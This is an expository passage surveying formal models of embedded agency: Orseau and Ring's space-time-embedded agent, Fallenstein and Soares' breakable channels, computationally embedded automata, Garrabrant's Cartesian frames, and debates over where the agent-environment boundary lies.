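An environment that contains the agent's program can reward or punish the program itself. Orseau and Ring point out that for any reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

With fixed channels, two programs that choose the same actions have the same expected reward. In the embedded model, an agent's reward could rise from 0 to 1 at every step because its designers added one unused bit to its program.

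The argument rules out an agent that is unbeatable in every environment, but some agent can still have the highest average value under ρ. If the designers limit the initial program to l bits, they have finitely many programs to compare, and at least one has the highest value. Environments that single out one program may have little influence on the average. Such an environment has to contain a description of that program, so if the shortest description takes 1,000 bits, a universal mixture gives the environment a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less.

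### Moving the computing into the environment

The outside machine gives a space-embedded agent more computing power than its world may contain. For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment runs the program as well as storing it. The probability πₜ(π′) that the outside machine outputs a proposal becomes the probability that the environment produces it from the program's bits. Both sums now describe what the environment does, so Orseau and Ring merge them:

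V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Each π is now the state of the agent's part of the world at one step, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The optimal agent is the initial state π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value V(π₁). Without this length limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent can grow later if the environment allows it. The model needs no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent does.

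Unlike in AIXI's planning formula, the agent can now benefit from improving its own hardware. A faster processor can raise the agent's expected utility by changing which states follow, and damage to the processor can lower it in the same way.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. If l is 10,000, the designers can set the cells in a 100 × 100 square, while the cells around it may be in any state. The utility is 1 at every step where a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", is intact, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the square and destroy the heart.

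The best initial square is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average. Orseau and Ring suggest that it may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways, but they do not construct such a square. As an agent, it can change everything except its heart, whereas their earlier survival agent had to keep its whole program.

### What the model gives up

After the first step, nothing in the Game of Life marks the edge of the agent. Patterns from the square spread outwards, others come in, and the heart may drift from its original cells. Orseau and Ring suggest treating the later states πₜ as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates. The window could cover the entire grid, with a utility function that counts all live cells, but the designers would still choose only the first square.

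Reflective stability has no special importance in this model, since a successor with different goals is just as good if it leads to the same states.

The model also contains no decisions by the agent in the usual sense, because the environment computes whatever the agent does. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who define the initial program exercise "genuine choice", and that these programmers are part of the environment too. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objects that this defines an agent's intelligence through a sort of super-intelligent designer who considers reality from outside, a position that an agent inside the world cannot take.

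Fallenstein and Soares argue that the definition also describes a program choosing its own next version. Such a program may run into the Löbian obstacle.

In their own model, Fallenstein and Soares keep the channels but allow them to fail. With some probability, the boundary between agent and environment breaks down before the next step, and the agent gets a utility assigned to that event. Suppose a breakdown is worth 0. An action with a 20% chance of breakdown that otherwise leads to a successor worth 0.9 is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An action with no chance of breakdown and a successor worth 0.8 is better. The model can therefore make an agent avoid breakdowns, but it does not describe what happens after one.

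Removing the channels can also remove information about alternative actions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model of the environment, which takes actions as inputs, from a joint model, which has no inputs and predicts only what the agent and environment do together. In the paper's example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can reset the bit by a fair coin toss or leave it unchanged, and it gets a noisy reading of the bit after each action.

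If readings are right 90% of the time, one reading after a reset makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the value shown. An agreeing reading after a hold raises them to 81 to 1, another raises them to 729 to 1, and so on. A model that covers every sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states. If the agent never holds more than twice in a row, however, the joint model needs only finitely many, because longer runs never occur. For the same reason, it does not predict what would happen after a third consecutive hold.

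An agent deciding whether to hold a third time needs that prediction. Soares raises the same difficulty for embedded agents in general. Without the channels, someone has to find the agent in the environment and work out what it "could have" done. If the agent and its world are both deterministic, it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if the agent gave a different output.

Soares also objects that Orseau and Ring's definition needs a distribution ρ that already expresses the designers' beliefs about the world. The definition therefore does little to explain how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ and that for narrow AI their model may be a step backward because it makes the agent's actions less explicit.

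Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The heart example supports their doubt, since the formula defines the best initial square but does not show what it would look like or whether it would learn. By contrast, AIXI's restrictive assumptions make it possible to prove how well it predicts its percepts.

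### Finding channels in a world without them

It may be possible to find channels in a world even if nobody built them in. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider worlds like the Game of Life, which can carry out any computation and follow the same local rule everywhere. Their agent is an automaton (a machine with finitely many internal states) that occupies some of the world's cells. It reads certain input cells, writes to certain output cells and updates its internal state.

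Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton is equivalent to an agent with a memory interacting with a partially observable Markov decision process. In this kind of environment, which is standard in reinforcement learning, the next state depends on the present state and the agent's action, and the agent observes only part of the state. The environment here has infinitely many possible states because the grid is unbounded.

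The proof requires the input cells to be exactly the cells outside the automaton that can affect its interior during one cycle. For a 3 × 3 block in the Game of Life and a cycle of one step, these are the 16 cells around the block. For a cycle of two steps, they are the 40 cells in a ring two cells wide. A glider has to cross this ring to reach the block, so the automaton always receives it as an input.

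The automaton is always smaller than its world. The 3 × 3 block has 2⁹ = 512 possible states, so if the surrounding ring never changes, the block must return to an earlier state within 512 steps and repeat from there. Lewandowski and colleagues prove more generally that no automaton of this kind can produce every sequence of inputs and outputs.

According to this result, an embedded agent can be described by its inputs and outputs, provided the input includes everything that can affect the agent. A robot's designers would normally count only its sensors as inputs, but a hammer or magnet can also change what is inside the casing. A description that counts only the sensors is accurate only while the casing keeps such things out, which is why Orseau wanted the robot's skull to be unbreakable.

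The equivalence also changes what "policy" means. In the proof, the automaton's interior cells update by the same law as the rest of the world. The agent's program is part of its internal state, so an environment that overwrites the program is only changing the agent's memory. The Mars rover's collision becomes a percept, and the rover responds to it by the same fixed laws. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore recover the fixed-channel agent, but not the distinction between learning and self-modification. Recovering that distinction would require specifying which part of the internal state counts as the decision rule.

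The result also assumes that the automaton occupies a fixed set of cells, so it does not directly cover a heart that drifts across the grid.

### Cartesian frames

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) treats the boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide the same world. It starts with a set W of possible worlds, each of which can be a complete history. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that gives a world in W for each agent-environment pair. It has no built-in inputs, outputs or time steps.

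One can write a small frame as a table. Here is one for the overclocking robot, with total rewards in place of worlds:

| The robot's choice | Overclocking is harmless | Overclocking scrambles the program |
|---|---|---|
| Work, then choose red | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Work, then choose blue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overclock, then choose red | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Overclock, then choose blue | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If overclocking is certain to scramble the program, only the right-hand column remains, and the last two rows become identical. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats identical rows as the same act. The robot then has three options instead of four, because it cannot choose a button after overclocking. AIXI's formula wrongly includes a choice the robot does not have.

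Inputs also depend on which rows the table contains. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. If the agent cannot see the weather, it has two options, to carry the umbrella or leave it. If it can see the weather, it has two more, to carry it only in rain or only in sunshine. In Garrabrant's terms, an agent can observe a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact.

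Garrabrant then adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row has the same world in that column because the agent can't affect it. The agent can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, it carries an umbrella. A frame can include a world without the agent and require no percepts from it, whereas AIXI's absence had to be imitated with an endless series of blank percepts.

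Frames can also represent some self-modifications. Garrabrant and colleagues model an agent that has made a commitment as a "subagent" of its earlier self, with fewer options. If the robot installs a program that can never choose blue, its successor has only the rows with red. A frame does not determine whether the robot would install this program. Garrabrant takes the agent's freedom to choose as basic and leaves aside what the agent does or should do. Determining whether the robot would install the program requires a utility function and a decision rule, which bring back all the difficulties of predicting and trusting successors.

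Garrabrant wants to keep what is useful in the fixed-channel model while treating it as "a high-level approximation with known limitations". Frames make the boundary between agent and environment a choice of description. One can compare several boundaries in the same world or move part of the agent into the environment.

### What depends on the boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices. These choices include where to draw the boundary and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input can count as adaptive, because its output varies with its input, or as fixed, because the mapping never changes. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later work.

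Even if the boundary between agent and environment is a choice, it affects the results. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers can treat a step that processes the agent's inputs as part of either the agent or the environment. The best achievable value may differ between these two descriptions of the same machine.

Suppose a screen shows one of two letters with equal probability, and a robot earns 1 for pressing the matching button. Its image software blurs the letters until they look alike. If we treat the software as part of the environment, the agent receives only the blurred image and can do no better than guess, which earns 0.5 on average. If we treat the software as part of the agent, the agent receives the clear image, and the best policy for that input earns 1.

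Suppose the robot can remove the blur. If the software is outside the boundary, removing the blur is an ordinary action, like cleaning a lens, and raises the best achievable value from 0.5 to 1. If the software is inside, removing the blur is a self-modification and doesn't raise the best achievable value, because the best policy was already worth 1. Everitt and colleagues' result that self-modification never raises the best achievable value therefore depends on where the boundary is. The result assumes that everything inside the boundary could already work perfectly, which isn't true of a machine that needs an upgrade.
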